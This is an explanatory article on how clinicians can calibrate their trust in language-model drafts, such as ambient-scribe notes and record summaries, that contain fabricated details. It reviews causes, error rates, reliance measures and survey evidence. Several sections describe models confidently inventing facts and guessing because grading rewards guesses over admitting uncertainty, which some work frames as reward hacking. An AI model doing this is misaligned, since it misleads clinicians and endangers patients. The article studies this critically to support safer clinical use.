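# Calibrating clinician trust in language-model outputs that contain fabrications

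## What does it mean to trust a language model's output to the right degree?

Clinicians use large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt, to draft consultation notes, summarise records and look up questions of diagnosis and treatment. Much of the output is accurate, but models also invent some content and present it as fact, and the invented parts read like the accurate ones. Researchers usually call such content hallucination, or occasionally confabulation. A plainer word is fabrication. A clinician who accepts all output will sooner or later act on a fabrication, while one who verifies every line may save no time. Researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand.

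Suppose a 58-year-old woman sees her doctor about a cough. An ambient scribe (software that listens to the consultation and uses a language model to write it up) drafts this note: "Dry cough for three weeks. No fever. Takes ramipril for high blood pressure. Chest clear. No known drug allergies." The first four statements are true, but nobody mentioned allergies. The fifth statement is as short and certain as the others, so its wording doesn't reveal the problem. The patient may in fact have no allergies, but the statement is still a fabrication because nothing in the consultation supports it.

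Real AI scribes have produced similar fabrications. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that staff who tried one in outpatient clinics found medications, drug allergies, weights and blood pressures in their drafts that nobody had mentioned during the visit. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants described a note that recorded a patient's affect as "euphoric" when it was not. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of scribes, gives another example, the documentation of physical examinations that never took place.

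### How a model comes to invent a detail

A language model uses the text so far (here the transcript, the instructions and the part of the note already written) to compute a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first fit the model to an enormous collection of text (pretraining) and then adjust it with further examples, ratings and rewards (post-training). As the model generates text, nothing compares a finished sentence with a source unless somebody adds a search or a checking step.

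*The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* (2025) puts fabrications down partly to the training data and partly to this word-by-word procedure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the procedure much less weight, since people also speak one word at a time. In their account the errors come from fitting a model to the patterns of language at all. The argument runs through an easier task. Imagine a program that only has to label statements as valid or invalid. A good text generator could do that job too, because its own probabilities would sort most of the valid statements from the invalid ones. Generating valid text is therefore at least as hard as labelling it, and Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower bound:

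rate of errors in generated text ≳ 2 × rate of mistakes in labelling

The bound includes correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text. It matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that didn't learn the date from its training text has no basis for an answer. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to give the date only if known. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

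A fabricated allergy line probably arises in a similar way, though Kalai and colleagues did not study clinical notes. Notes usually include an allergy line, and it very often reads "no known drug allergies", so a model is likely to produce those words whether or not anyone asked the patient. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes more generally how a false continuation can be more probable than the true one when correct facts are rare in the training text.

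Post-training does not teach models to leave the line blank, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 and a blank scores zero, so guessing has the better expected score however slim the chance. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when the most anyone could defend is "sometime in autumn". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters, whose preferences steer much of post-training, often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones. This preference helps explain why the invented line sounds like the lines around it.

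The explanation that models fabricate because grading rewards guessing is persuasive but incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrications to both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but do not separate the two empirically. Their analysis therefore doesn't show how many fabrications better grading would remove.

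### Fabrication and other errors

A note drafted by a language model can contain errors other than fabrications, and a doctor has to look in a different place for each kind.

| Error | In the cough consultation | Where a doctor would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note gives "no known drug allergies", though nobody discussed allergies | In the recording, or by asking the patient |
| Omission | The patient mentioned losing weight and the note leaves it out | In the recording; nothing in the note points to the gap |
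| Outdated knowledge | The model suggests a treatment that guidelines have since dropped | In the current guideline |
| Faulty reasoning | The model blames a virus and overlooks ramipril, a well-known cause of dry cough | In the note itself, with some pharmacology |

Much of the medical literature uses "hallucination" for several kinds of error. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, which is broad enough to include faulty reasoning. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls hallucination an umbrella term and divides it into seven categories, including outdated claims, fabricated references, faulty chains of reasoning and failure to follow instructions.

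How broadly a study defines hallucination affects its findings. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a result from Kim and colleagues that more than 64% of hallucinations were associated with limits in reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. It advises caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset. Caution also seems right because, if faulty reasoning counts as hallucination by definition, a large share of hallucinations will involve reasoning, and the figure is then little help in estimating how often models invent a patient's allergy status.

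Other researchers distinguish between types of error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counts inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately in summaries of 100 emergency visits, and suggests that where an error appears in a summary may depend on its type. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) separated hallucinations from omissions and found that omissions were more common.

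Incorrect advice is any wrong recommendation, whether or not it contains invented content. A model can recommend the wrong antibiotic using only real facts, and it can support the right one with a trial that never took place. An experiment that gives doctors a wrong diagnosis and counts how many accept it measures their response to incorrect advice. It doesn't measure whether they would have noticed an invented allergy line, because they might catch a wrong diagnosis from general medical knowledge but couldn't use that knowledge to check what a particular patient mentioned.

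### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which drew together research on people working with autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controllers. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because this definition requires only an expectation, it can apply to software, even though some philosophers object that people can only rely on software, never trust it.

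Reliance is what a clinician does with a draft, whether that is accepting, checking, changing or discarding it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape that attitude, which in turn shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all make behaviour differ from what trust alone would suggest. A doctor who distrusts the scribe may sign its note anyway because six patients are waiting, and another who trusts it may still read every line out of habit. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a poor guide to how either doctor behaves, which is a reason to be wary of studies that infer behaviour from attitudes.

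Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust, which falls short of the system's capability, leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

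In single decisions, researchers call it over-reliance when a clinician accepts output that should have been rejected, and under-reliance when a clinician rejects output that should have been accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) traces under-reliance to several sources, including people's belief that they can decide well without advice and a settled view that the system's advice is inferior.

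Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, is one route to over-reliance. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, stress that it needs a recommendation to act on, and they propose a companion concept for cases without one. A radiologist whose software flags nothing on an X-ray may take that as reassurance, even if the software misses one nodule in twenty. Karraz and Shahin offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet. If they are right, omissions in a drafted note could mislead in the same way. A doctor who sees no mention of weight loss in a tidy summary might assume that the patient reported none.

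### Why one level of trust is not enough

Suppose 98 of every 100 statements from the scribe are sound, and the doctor has 98% confidence in each one. That confidence is right on average, but it doesn't help the doctor judge the allergy line, because the same 98% applies to every line in the note. If each statement independently has a 2% chance of being invented, a note of 20 statements has about one chance in three of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

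Lee and See anticipated this. They want trust to have resolution as well as calibration, meaning that a large change in capability should produce a large change in trust. A doctor who trusts an excellent scribe and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right for one of them. They also want trust to be functionally specific, so that it follows the capability of each function of a system, and temporally specific, so that it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

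Model performance appears to vary substantially between tasks. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviews 11 studies of dementia and mild cognitive impairment. The models were rated highest for educating patients and caregivers and for extracting structured information, and lowest for classifying diagnoses and selecting treatments. Models also differ from one another on the same task. In one study, GPT-4 invented 3 scores on a standard cognitive test and LLaMA-2 invented 27. The evidence is limited, since only two of the 11 studies quantified hallucinations or errors and none followed clinical use prospectively. Still, it gives doctors no reason to trust a model's choice of drug as much as they trust its patient leaflets.

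Reliable outputs are harder to tell from unreliable ones with a language model than with an autopilot, which has modes, or a controller, which has alarms, because fluent text gives few visible signs of error. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, readers often cannot distinguish model output from expert writing. A doctor who wants to adjust trust line by line needs some other cue, such as knowing that nobody mentioned allergies when the output refers to them.

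Clinicians should match their trust to what a language model can do, rather than simply trust it less. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. They suggest that people who are more trusting may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's abilities, but say this needs more study.

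### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of reliance, since a doctor who agrees with a correct answer may have known it already. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) instead record the person's first answer, then the AI's advice, then the person's final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice coincide, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement, and they summarise the other four with two ratios.

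Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer:

RAIR = (first answer wrong, advice correct, final answer correct) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice correct)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps that answer against incorrect advice:

RSR = (first answer right, advice incorrect, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice incorrect)

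RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Low RAIR means under-reliance and low RSR means over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on members of the public who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, RSR was 72% and RAIR only 30%. These participants usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed, whether or not that answer was right.

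Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two ratios to 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then could revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, a retrieval-augmented model (one that is given documents found by a search and cites them in its answers). Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

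The average alone could not have revealed that. In their data there were 171 decisions in which the physician was wrong and CORA right, and 48 in which the physician was right and CORA wrong. From those totals one can construct imaginary groups that behave quite differently and set them beside the real one:

| Group | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
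| Chanda and colleagues' physicians | 110 | 23 | 82.6% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Imaginary group that never gives up a right answer | 87 | 0 | 82.6% | 50.9% | 100% |
| Imaginary group that always yields to incorrect advice | 135 | 48 | 82.6% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Imaginary group that copies CORA every time | 171 | 48 | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |

The first three groups have identical accuracy, yet the third loses every right answer that CORA contradicts. Chanda and colleagues would expect automation bias to produce high RAIR with RSR near zero, but the real physicians did not show that pattern. The last row complicates this result, because copying the model without thinking would have scored higher than the physicians did. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would therefore have reason to encourage copying. In terms of performance, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when person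 and AI together beat either one alone, and the physicians did not meet that standard. Chanda and colleagues nevertheless put them in the "appropriate reliance" quadrant, based on the two ratios.

RSR excludes some of the correct answers that physicians abandoned. Of the 23 lost answers, only 17 followed incorrect advice. By subtraction, the other six were right answers that CORA shared, and these are left out. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on just 48 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. The scribe presents a more basic problem, since both ratios require a first answer from the human and a doctor who receives a finished draft has never written one. The ratios suit experiments on incorrect advice much better than the everyday task of finding an invented line in a note.

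### How much checking is worth the time

For that everyday task the decision is whether to check a particular statement. Let p be the chance that the statement is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check, with L and c in the same unit. Without a check the expected loss is p × L. With one, the doctor pays c and still misses some errors, for a total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when

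p × d × L > c

Suppose, as an invented example, that a check takes 2 minutes (c) and finds 80% of errors (d), and that a missed error takes 60 minutes to put right later (L). If the probability of an error (p) is 0.05, the check saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes, so it is worth doing. If p is 0.02, the expected saving is 0.96 minutes and the check is not worth doing. The break-even probability is c ÷ (d × L), here just above 4%.

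If the statement is instead a drug dose that could seriously harm the patient, and L is 6,000, the savings become 240 and 96, so checking is easily worthwhile at both error rates. It would remain worthwhile until errors were rarer than about one in 2,400. A doctor can therefore be right to verify a dose but leave a line about the patient's hobbies unchecked in the same note, even when the two lines are equally likely to be wrong.

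Individual errors in the emergency summaries described above had a low potential for harm on average, but this average is also misleading. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, warns that omissions and hallucinations in drafted notes can change how a patient is managed. This favours spending the checking time on allergies, doses and diagnoses rather than skimming the whole text evenly.

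The value of d depends on the kind of check. Rereading the cough note takes little effort but will rarely expose the allergy line, because the line is plausible and consistent with everything around it. Schemmer and colleagues note that when errors are random and undetectable, nobody can sort good advice from bad case by case, so the best policy is to follow whichever of the person and the machine does better on average. Checks outside the text can expose errors that rereading misses. If rereading takes 0.5 units and finds 5% of fabrications, it saves 15 units at p = 0.05 and L = 6,000, whereas the two-unit check of the recording or the patient saves 240.

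The doctor does not know p and has to estimate it, and that estimate reflects how much the doctor trusts the model. A doctor who puts the risk at 2% when it is 5% will skip a check that was worth making in the 60-unit case, and one who makes the opposite error will waste time on an unnecessary check. A confidence figure from the model would improve the estimate only if it matched how often the model is right. The formula also treats c and L as if the same person bore both. In a clinic, the doctor spends the two minutes and the patient bears most of the loss, so a doctor under time pressure who counts mainly the minutes will check less than the formula implies.

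## How often do clinicians meet fabrications, and how often do they check?

A doctor deciding which statements to check needs at least a rough idea of how often the model is wrong. Published error rates range from under 2% to over 65%. Studies test different models on different tasks, count different units and define errors differently, so a rate means little without those details.

Many clinicians now face this decision. *Activated, Not Audited* (Idem Labs, 2026) reports that roughly half of US non-federal acute care hospitals used generative AI in the health record by the end of 2025. Idem Labs, which argues for independent evaluation of such tools, also reports that users of Epic, a widely used record system, run its summary feature more than 16 million times a month.

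### Answering questions

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks, using a broad definition of hallucination that covers faulty reasoning as well as invention. Three tasks test reasoning by asking a model to judge a suggested answer that may be wrong, notice when no option in a multiple-choice question is right, or recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test recall of the medical literature, for example by giving an article's title and asking for its address in PubMed, an index of medical papers.

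The median rate of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for the four models specialised for medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 87.6% with a plain prompt and over 97% when told to reason step by step. MedGemma, a medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that broad knowledge and reasoning protect against hallucination better than narrow medical training does. Some of the gap may simply arise because medical models such as MedAlpaca-13B build on small, early open models.

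These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because several of the tasks are designed to provoke errors. The medians also combine the PubMed and reasoning tasks, so they give no separate rate for invented references.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a much lower rate for clinical questions. Evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%) from a tool for African primary care. They defined this as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, and only some of the 50 were fabrications in the narrow sense. In one, the tool stated that there were no signs of dehydration although the clinician's note did not mention hydration, the same kind of error as the invented allergy line. In another, it expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". For 20 of the 50, the evaluators'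 comments did not make the problem clear.

### Drafting notes and summarising records

The best-known figures for note drafting come from Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the annotators judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or management. About one sentence in 155 therefore contained a significant hallucination.

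Bodanki, Capone and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 12%, in a 2026 preprint evaluating Epic's IP Insights, which summarises patients' records, across a health system with seven hospitals. This is a percentage of pieces of text much smaller than a summary, although the headline of Yesil Science's article on the results, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), could suggest that 12% of summaries contain a hallucination.

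The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into "atomic content units", each roughly a single fact, and checks each one. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on five more and ran it on the remaining 671. Those summaries contained 40,452 units, and the detector flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven of the 60 or so units in an average summary.

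The detector disagreed with the physicians on nine of the 295 units in the five validation summaries (96.95% agreement). That 3% disagreement is a quarter of the 12% rate that the detector is supposed to measure. If the same pattern held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 9% if every disagreement were a false alarm, or nearer 15% if every one were a missed hallucination. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector performs across a wide range of patients. Yesil Science calls the flagged units fabricated but does not give the detector's definition of a hallucination.

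The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Records often repeat information, so a summary may still include everything important, but it could also leave out a lot. When summaries were regenerated, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs compared matched in meaning, so a doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next is sound.

Physicians make errors in summaries too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compares physicians' and a model's narratives for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated the two sets about equal in quality, though the model's narratives were more likely to contain errors, particularly omissions and inaccuracies. But the physicians' narratives were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable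 to MD-Produced Ones*. One possible reason is that the physicians knew things that nobody had written in the notes. A physician's statement may therefore be true even if nothing in the record supports it, whereas a model given only the record has no other source of information about the patient.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries in a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. The physicians' summaries were slightly more complete, which may explain part of the gap.

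### Repeating false details

A model can also pass on a false statement from its input. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested this in two studies. In the first, published in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, they wrote 300 vignettes (short patient cases), each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a condition that doesn't exist. *Clinical AI Hallucination* (Respan, 2026), a software vendor's guide for developers, reports that six models repeated or elaborated on the detail at an overall rate of 65.9%, and 83% in the worst case. A short warning in the prompt reduced the overall rate to 44.2%. The guide also reports that GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o on the same vignettes in a 2026 follow-up.

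The second study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers used health myths from Reddit, 300 scenarios written by physicians, and real discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that the models were less easily misled by social media posts than by doctors' notes, for which the error rate was 47%. Mount Sinai's press release says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

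Both rates apply only when the input already contains a falsehood, so they don't measure how often a model invents one. But they do suggest how a single fabrication could spread. Suppose the doctor signs the cough note without removing its allergy line. A model that later summarises the record may well repeat "no known drug allergies" from the signed note. If it does, a second doctor who checks the summary against the record will find that the two agree.

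### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Researchers have also counted how many documents contain hallucinations. In 2024, MDedge reported that Mendel, a clinical AI company, had found at least one hallucination in almost every summary of medical records by GPT-4o or Llama-3. Mendel's Wael Salloum described summaries that gave "no known drug allergies" for patients who did have allergies. Because Mendel's result counts whole summaries, it isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

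| Task | Models or tool | Unit counted | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (Kim and colleagues) | Seven general-purpose models, up to 2025 | Response | Incorrect, illogical or unsupported content | 23.4% (median) |
| Primary care advice (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*) | Decision support tool | Response | Fabricated or clinically inaccurate content | 3.4% |
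| Note drafting (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) | 18 set-ups | Sentence | Content with no basis in the source | 1.47% |
| Record summaries (Yesil Science) | Epic IP Insights, 2026 | Content unit | A flag from the automated detector | 11.79% |
| Record summaries (MDedge) | GPT-4o or Llama-3, 2024 | Whole summary | At least one hallucination | Almost all |
| Vignettes with a planted detail (Respan) | Six models, 2025 | Response | Repeating or elaborating on the detail | 65.9% |

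The same tool could produce both the 12% and the "almost all". If each of the 60 units in a summary has an independent 11.79% chance of being wrong, more than 99.9% of summaries will contain at least one error. Even at 1.47% per sentence, 59% of 60-sentence documents would contain one. Real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower both percentages, but the share of documents with an error can still be much larger than the share of sentences or other units with one.

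The people who judge the output also disagree about what to count. Kim and colleagues asked seven annotators with medical training to mark hallucinations in responses to 20 published case reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the level of risk. One annotator objected that a timeline left out the patient's gastric bypass, another that it ignored the timing of two visits, and a third that it put some findings in the wrong place.

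Differences between models can be larger still. Kim and colleagues recorded hallucination rates of 24.6% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the models had to put events from the case reports in order. An average of the two rates would mislead users of either model. The newest models named in these measurements, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for the models clinicians use now, and a hospital would do better to measure its own tool on its own notes.

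### What clinicians report

Kim and colleagues also ran a survey in late 2024. In their abstract, they describe 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had met a medical hallucination and 84.7% considered hallucinations capable of harming patients. Both figures look weaker in the detailed account of the survey. It lists 75 participants, of whom only 23 were physicians and most of the others were medical researchers or data analysts. Participants most often reported meeting hallucinations in literature reviews (38 mentions), compared with 15 mentions for diagnosis and four for summaries of health records. The account also lists only 37 people who had met a hallucination, which is hard to reconcile with 91.8%. Of the 59 people who rated the impact of hallucinations, 50 (also 84.7%) chose something above "no impact", but 22 of those 50 called the impact low.

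Fifty-one participants (85%) compared the output with other sources when they encountered a hallucination. This is what people do once they suspect an error, but they may never suspect a fluent fabrication.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian teaching hospital and its university between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI (mostly ChatGPT) at least once a week for documentation, mostly letters and discharge summaries. These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had met at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. The survey grouped wrong doses, fabricated findings and omissions together, so it doesn't show how many users had met a fabrication.

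Leaving 30% of outputs without a full check may be careless or sensible. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong and skim the rest. The phrase "line by line" also doesn't specify what the reader compared the text with. Someone who only reread the cough note could honestly report having verified all of it, including the allergy line.

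Users who had met an error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that experiencing failure corrects people's trust. It is just as plausible that people who check more find more errors, in which case some of the 20 users who had met no error had probably missed one. Users who trusted the tools' accuracy more also tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31), although here too the survey can't show which came first. Most users (73.2%) were concerned about factual errors or hallucinations, but checking was still incomplete.

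In the evaluation of Epic's tool, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science treats this as evidence of scepticism, but it is at least as striking that nearly half were comfortable when summaries had an average of seven flagged units each.

### What clinicians actually do

Clinicians can misjudge their own work. In a pilot at Stanford, 11 physicians received discharge summaries drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechTarget reports that more than 65% thought the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Clinicians may be no more accurate when they estimate how much they check, and they have an extra reason to overstate it, since few would want to admit signing a note they had not read properly.

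Feedback on real drafts is closer to practice, but it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Feedback on 100 of the Stanford summaries turned up some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians marked 75 of 208 summaries as negative, for reasons that included hallucination, missing information and excessive length. A reported error rate of 1% could mean that the tool is wrong 1% of the time and readers notice every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they notice one error in ten.

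Edit rates are more direct evidence of whether clinicians check AI drafts. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but attending physicians, who are senior to them, flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones. This makes it less likely that residents made fewer edits because the AI drafts were better. If the attendings read the summaries after the residents had finished editing, the residents had already left those errors in.

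A record of edits still can't show how carefully someone read. A doctor who checks every dose, finds them all correct and changes nothing leaves the same record as one who signs without reading. Reading time would help separate the two. MDedge mentions a 2024 study at the University of California San Diego in which using language models to answer patients' messages increased the time doctors spent on them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that a team there, which trained a model on real patient messages, plans to measure how long doctors spend editing its drafts. But reading time is also an indirect measure, because a slow reader can miss an invented line. The clearest test is to give doctors a draft with a known error and see whether they catch it.

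### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

A lower error rate in drafts does not guarantee an equal improvement in signed notes. At the rate flagged in the Epic summaries, a reader would encounter an error about every eight units. At Asgari and colleagues' rate, it would be one sentence in 68, and at 0.1%, one in 1,000. Someone who reads hundreds of sound statements for each bad one gets little reward for paying attention, and each check is worth less when an error is less likely. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because glaring ones are the easiest for developers to find and fix.

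Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 statements and a careful reader catches 80% of them, so four remain. A better model makes only 10, but the reader has relaxed and catches 40%, so six remain. With these numbers, halving the model's error rate leaves fewer errors in the signed notes only if the reader still catches more than 60%.

Clinicians may check less as models improve, but how much less is uncertain. The Romanian survey fits this idea, since users who had met no error reported checking less, though Stoiacovici and colleagues did not follow anyone over time. To find out whether switching to a better model makes its patients safer, a hospital would have to count the errors left in signed notes as well as those in drafts.

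## What do people expect of an answer from a computer?

How carefully clinicians check an answer depends partly on where they think it came from. Most used databases, calculators and search engines long before they used a language model. Using those tools encourages habits that work well for stored or calculated answers but can make a fabrication look trustworthy.

### Habits from earlier software

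When a doctor opens the allergy field in a conventional health record, the software displays the patient's entry or, if there is none, leaves the field blank. The entry may be wrong, but somebody must have made it, and the system usually logs who and when. Users learn to assume that an answer comes from a record. That assumption fails for a scribe's draft, as the allergy line in the cough note shows.

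An answer is weaker evidence the more often it would appear without anything to support it. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors ask about allergies in half of all consultations. In the conventional record, an entry appears 99% of the time when the doctor asked and 0.1% of the time when the doctor didn't. An entry therefore raises the probability that the doctor asked from 50% to 99.9% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.001)). The scribe writes an allergy line in 95% of notes when the doctor asked, but also in 60% when the doctor didn't. Its line raises the probability only to 61% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60)), so anyone who reads it like a database entry will be far too sure that the doctor asked.

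Precise details mislead for a similar reason. A blood pressure of 138/84 in a conventional record suggests that somebody took a reading, because people rarely type such figures without one. Exact figures from a colleague suggest that the colleague looked them up or remembers them. But a model can produce "138/84" simply because notes often have a blood pressure in that format at that point.

A calculator gives the same result each time for the same input, so people can usually catch typing mistakes by adding up a column twice and comparing the totals. Language-model software usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Most of the regenerated Epic summaries differed in this way. Conflicting answers are a useful warning, but matching answers are only weak confirmation, because a false statement that is very probable in its context may come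 back every time. Developers can make the software always choose the most probable word, which makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate.

A traditional search engine returns links to existing pages. The reader can open one, see who wrote it and when, and compare it with others. In Penn State's *Q&A*, an interview about trust in ChatGPT and other information sources, the graduate researcher Yongnam Jung describes focus groups whose members liked the variety of Google's results and that anybody can correct a Wikipedia entry. A single generated answer has neither advantage, and it has no author to look up.

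However, not everyone reads search results carefully. *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) summarises earlier research in which people relied too heavily on the first results and trusted familiar sources too much. People who rarely looked past the first link may be no more careful with generated text.

Searching and generating have also become harder to tell apart. Someone who types a question into a familiar search box may now get generated text above the links. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults said in February 2026 that they read the AI summaries above search results. TechSpot reports that Pew also found 49% of US adults using chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that most of these users search for information with them.

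### What people think a chatbot does

Peter Lee, in *First Contact*, the opening chapter of his 2023 book on GPT-4 in medicine, writes that new users often start by thinking of such systems as a smart search engine. Lee leads research at Microsoft, which partners with OpenAI, and he used GPT-4 for more than six months before its release. He adds that GPT-4 tries to give a reasoned answer instead of a page of links, and that it can follow a conversation. After a question about the diabetes drug metformin, for example, a user can call the drug "it".

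His remark about new users is an informal observation, and he does not count how many think this way. He also argues for partnership between clinicians and AI by calling GPT-4 "fundamentally no better than a web search engine or a textbook". This is a reasonable warning against awe, but the comparison is imperfect because readers can trace what they find in a textbook or through a search engine to an author, and they may not be able to do that with GPT-4's text.

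A survey gives some idea of how common the confusion is. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data they released. One question asked what an AI system like ChatGPT actually does when it responds:

| Answer chosen | All adults |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
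| It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

The next-word answer is correct, but experience with chatbots did not seem to help people choose it. Among regular users, 44% chose the database answer and only 27% the next-word answer. About half of all respondents (51%) knew that these systems can make things up. The figures for users (49%) and non-users (52%) differed by less than the survey's margin of error.

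Mishra worries that people who believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust those answers too much. The worry is reasonable, but his figures don't show whether the people who chose the database also trusted the answers more. The question may also make the public look more confused than it is. Some chatbots search the web before they reply, so people who think these chatbots look things up are partly right, even though no database holds the exact answer.

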